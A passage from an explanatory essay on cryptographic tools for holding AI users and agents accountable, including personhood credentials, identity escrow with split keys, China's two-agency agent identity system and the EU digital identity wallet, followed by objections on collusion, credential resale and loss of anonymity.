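If OpenAI had required such codes in 2025, it would have matched the Tumbler Ridge shooter's second account to her banned one without needing her name, unless she had used another credential. But another provider would have seen an unrelated code and let her open an account.

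A provider that accepts credentials from three issuers may have to allow each person three accounts. Even so, a network like the one that copied Claude would be much harder to build. A reseller would need credentials from at least 8,000 people to open 24,000 accounts, whereas email addresses may be enough today.

Adler and colleagues prefer several issuers to one, because a single issuer could shut people out of every service that required its credential. But bans would be useless if each person could get unlimited credentials. They also want credentials to expire or require regular checks, so that thieves and buyers cannot use them for long. If a renewed credential has a new secret key, though, it also produces a new code, and a banned user can return.

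A marketplace could use the same credential to confirm that a real person stands behind each AI agent, notice when one person is running twenty of them, and suspend that person if the agents cheat. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that the credential would not help a victim who wants to sue, because it does not identify anyone.

### Splitting the key to a sealed name

Identity escrow could give the victim someone to sue. Suppose the clinic's reseller had required every customer to leave an encrypted name, which the reseller would store but could not read. The customer's phone would encrypt the name with a key made for that account and split the key among three holders, such as a court office, a privacy regulator and a civil liberties group. A zero-knowledge proof would show the reseller that the encrypted record contains the name on a government credential and that any two holders together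 can decrypt it.

The key can be split using points on a line. Suppose the key is 40 and the phone picks a random step of 7. The holders receive 47, 54 and 61. If the first and third holders cooperate, their numbers differ by 14 over two steps, so each step is 7 and the key is 47 − 7 = 40. The first holder alone can't tell whether the key is 40 with a step of 7, or 12 with a step of 35. Real systems again use remainders, so that one share reveals nothing about the key.

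After the break-in, the clinic would show a court its server log and ask for an order covering one account. Two holders would check the order and send their shares to the court, which could then open that customer's record. Every other record would stay sealed, because each has its own key. The customer could contest the accusation before a judge, a step missing from Crapis and Buterin's scheme.

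Requiring two of the three holders to cooperate protects against both abuse and accidents. If each holder independently has a 5% chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least two are corrupt is about 0.7%, compared with 5% for a single holder. If each instead has a 5% chance of losing its share, the court would be unable to recover the name about 0.7% of the time, compared with almost 10% if there were only two holders and it needed both. These figures assume the holders are independent, and a government that can command two of them can bypass this protection.

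Sealing a name also protects anonymity less durably than a blind signature does, because someone who copies the sealed records today and breaks the encryption in ten years can read every name.

### China's split between two agencies

He and colleagues describe a national system that splits the information, rather than a key, between two government bodies. They justify its tracing power by arguing that a victim has no legal remedy against an unknown actor. They limit this claim to actions with legal consequences, such as fraud, injury or breach of contract. Reputations and preventive measures are not enough in such cases, because damaging an offender's reputation does not compensate the victim and some harmful actions will get past any preventive measure.

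Arbel and colleagues also want to tie every agent's action to a human, though they would do it through a registry of companies. But the argument shows only that a victim needs somebody to sue, and that could be someone other than the user. Under the SAFE draft, the clinic could sue the developer, and compensation could also come from an insurer or a deposit. The case for naming the user is strongest when the user ordered the harm, because making someone else pay would not stop the user from doing it again.

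In the Chinese system, the Ministry of Public Security checks a person's identity once, including their face. It then gives the State Information Center, a public body under China's economic planning agency, a reference number for that person. The center always receives the same number for the same person, but any other organisation would receive a different one. The center links the person's agents to the number and issues each agent a credential.

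| Party | What it holds | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Public Security | The person's name and reference number | Which agents the person runs |
| State Information Center | The reference number and the agents linked to it | The person's name |
| Website that an agent calls | The agent's identifier, and proof that a verified person or organisation stands behind it | The reference number and the name |

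When an agent calls a service that requires accountability, it presents a fresh proof and the service keeps a record. To trace the agent, a legal authority first orders the center to hand over the reference number, then orders the ministry to reveal the name. Neither agency sees both the agent and the name, even during the trace, so a thief who broke into only one of them could not link the two.

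This separation depends on law and organisation, not on a mathematical barrier. As He and colleagues concede, the state can compel both agencies, no technical control would block an improper request, and the person being traced does not learn of it. Each agency can log its own step, but no oversight body can currently combine the logs to check a whole trace. The ministry that holds the names also oversees China's police, who would likely make the requests.

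The design also makes ordinary bans harder. A website sees only an agent's identifier, so a banned person can link a new agent and return. The center can block all of a person's agents, but only at the formal request of authorised government agencies. The paper leaves open how a blocked person could appeal. If the design also gave each person a separate code for each website, as a personhood credential does, websites could enforce their own bans without involving the state.

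He and colleagues accept that splitting a cryptographic key among several holders would resist abuse better than their two-agency design. They chose that design because the ministry's existing identity service already returned reference numbers this way, and a shared key would have meant rebuilding the service. They recommend against escrow wherever courts cannot restrain the tracing authority, but decline to judge whether China's courts can. That is the most important question about the system, though their silence on it is understandable because some of them work for the agencies involved.

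### What people can already use

The cryptography is mature, but its use to hold AI users accountable is mostly still a proposal.

| System | Function | Status |
|---|---|---|
| RSA blind signatures | Prove that an issuer approved somebody | In commercial use |
| British Columbia's Person Credential | Shows that the holder is a person | Already being issued in 2024 |
| World ID, formerly Worldcoin | Shows that the holder is a unique person, using an iris scan | 6 million sign-ups announced by July 2024 |
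| EU Digital Identity Wallet | Lets people prove selected facts about themselves | Each member state must offer one by the end of 2026 |
| China's agent identity system | Links agents to a sealed identity | Built, with a public launch planned for the third quarter of 2026 |
| Names sealed under three key-holders for AI accounts | Lets a court identify a user | Proposal |

Denis and colleagues list a Google VPN and Apple's Private Relay, which hides people's browsing, among the uses of blind signatures. Persona, which checks identities for OpenAI and Anthropic, also uses them in a product called Relay. A business disguises a token before Persona signs it, so Persona cannot trace the token back to the business's request. In the Claude identity check, however, Anthropic's staff can view a user's documents through Persona.

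World ID is the closest thing to a large-scale personhood credential, though Adler and colleagues did not assess whether it meets their requirements. Several governments restricted it because of its data collection, and some later lifted the restrictions. Adler and colleagues say they do not endorse World ID, but several contributors to their paper worked at OpenAI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded the company behind World ID and could profit if websites began to require such credentials.

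He and colleagues had no usage figures for the Chinese system when they wrote, because it was still in internal testing. They promised to report later how often agents misbehaved and how often the authorities traced someone. They also said a count of zero traces would prove little, since it could mean the system deterred misuse or hardly anyone used it.

The EU wallet is an app that holds digital versions of documents such as identity cards. A user could prove to a chatbot provider that they are over 18 without showing their name or date of birth. European law forbids issuers from tracking, without users' permission, where they use their credentials. He and colleagues point out that the planned technical formats do not enforce this ban. The issuer's signature looks the same every time the user shows a given credential, so an issuer that obtained a website's records could recognise the signature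 and identify the visitor. Blinding removes this link. Governments could instead issue batches of single-use credentials, which would stop two websites from matching their records of a visitor but would not stop the issuer from identifying that person.

The wallet could replace many of the passport uploads that providers now require. But it has no built-in way for a court to reveal a hidden name, so it would not by itself help the clinic find its attacker.

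### Objections

Anyone can sell the use of a genuine credential, as the people who reportedly verify Claude accounts for Russians already do with their documents. A limit of one credential per person raises the price, because a ban on the buyer also locks out the seller. The risk of a ban will not deter a construction worker who never planned to use Claude. In the Chinese system, a person who has passed the identity check once can link any number of agents, so one hired person could supply a whole fleet. If a court opened the sealed record, it would find the seller, who might be able to say who paid. Holders who were coerced are in a worse position, because the record identifies them and they may be afraid to explain. Issuers would need to give them a safe way to cancel a credential.

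Key-holders might also collude. Two of them could open a record without anyone else noticing, because copying a share leaves the original in place. Choosing holders with opposing interests reduces the risk, and publishing the number of records opened might expose systematic abuse if the holders reported honestly. The civil liberties group in the clinic example would have a reason to speak up if somebody pressed it for its share, but the other two holders could open the record without it.

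Even if nobody opens the record, a user's conversation may identify them. The nurse might name her hospital and describe her shifts. He and colleagues give the example of an agent that books one household's appointments, and admit that no identity system could hide whom it works for. A payment card or a network address can also identify a user. If a provider accepted a fresh blind-signed token for each conversation, it could not combine details from several conversations, but it would also have no stable code to ban. Short retention periods are therefore necessary even when the provider doesn't know anyone's name.

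Small groups offer little anonymity. If a biology model is open only to approved virologists, and a user proves that she is one and works in Estonia, she may be one of only nine people who fit that description. A colleague could probably guess which of them had asked a particular question. Timing can also identify a user, because only one person may have collected a token at 3:01 and used it at 3:02. Users can reduce these risks by collecting tokens in advance and proving as few facts as possible. Those steps would not help much in a specialised field, though its members often have to identify themselves to get vetted access anyway.

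Escrow is most dangerous where a government can order disclosure freely. Security experts have long opposed giving governments special access to encrypted systems, because it creates a single target for thieves, adds complexity and sets a precedent. He et al. argue that splitting the data removes the single target and eases the concern about complexity, but they admit that it does not address the precedent. Governments can later extend a tracing power meant for serious crime to minor offences. He et al. propose an independent overseer, expiry dates for tracing powers and published statistics, but a determined government can ignore all of these.

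Putting the key-holders in different countries would protect better, since no single government could command two of them. It would also slow legitimate cases and let foreign holders block them. He and colleagues predict that countries with strong courts will refuse tracing requests from countries without them, so agents' identities will not be accepted everywhere. If so, a victim in a country with weak courts might never learn the name of an attacker abroad. That is a real drawback, but granting such requests would also let that country's government unmask dissidents abroad.

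Finally, people without documents may be unable to get a credential. An issuer could use fingerprints or iris scans instead, or accept people whom existing members vouch for. Scans require the issuer to process sensitive data, and vouching could let someone with several separate circles of friends collect several credentials. Adler and colleagues also warn that a hostile government could silence critics by denying them credentials. Having several issuers helps if at least one is outside that government's control. Providers can also exclude fewer people by asking for credentials only for high-risk uses, as they can with document checks.
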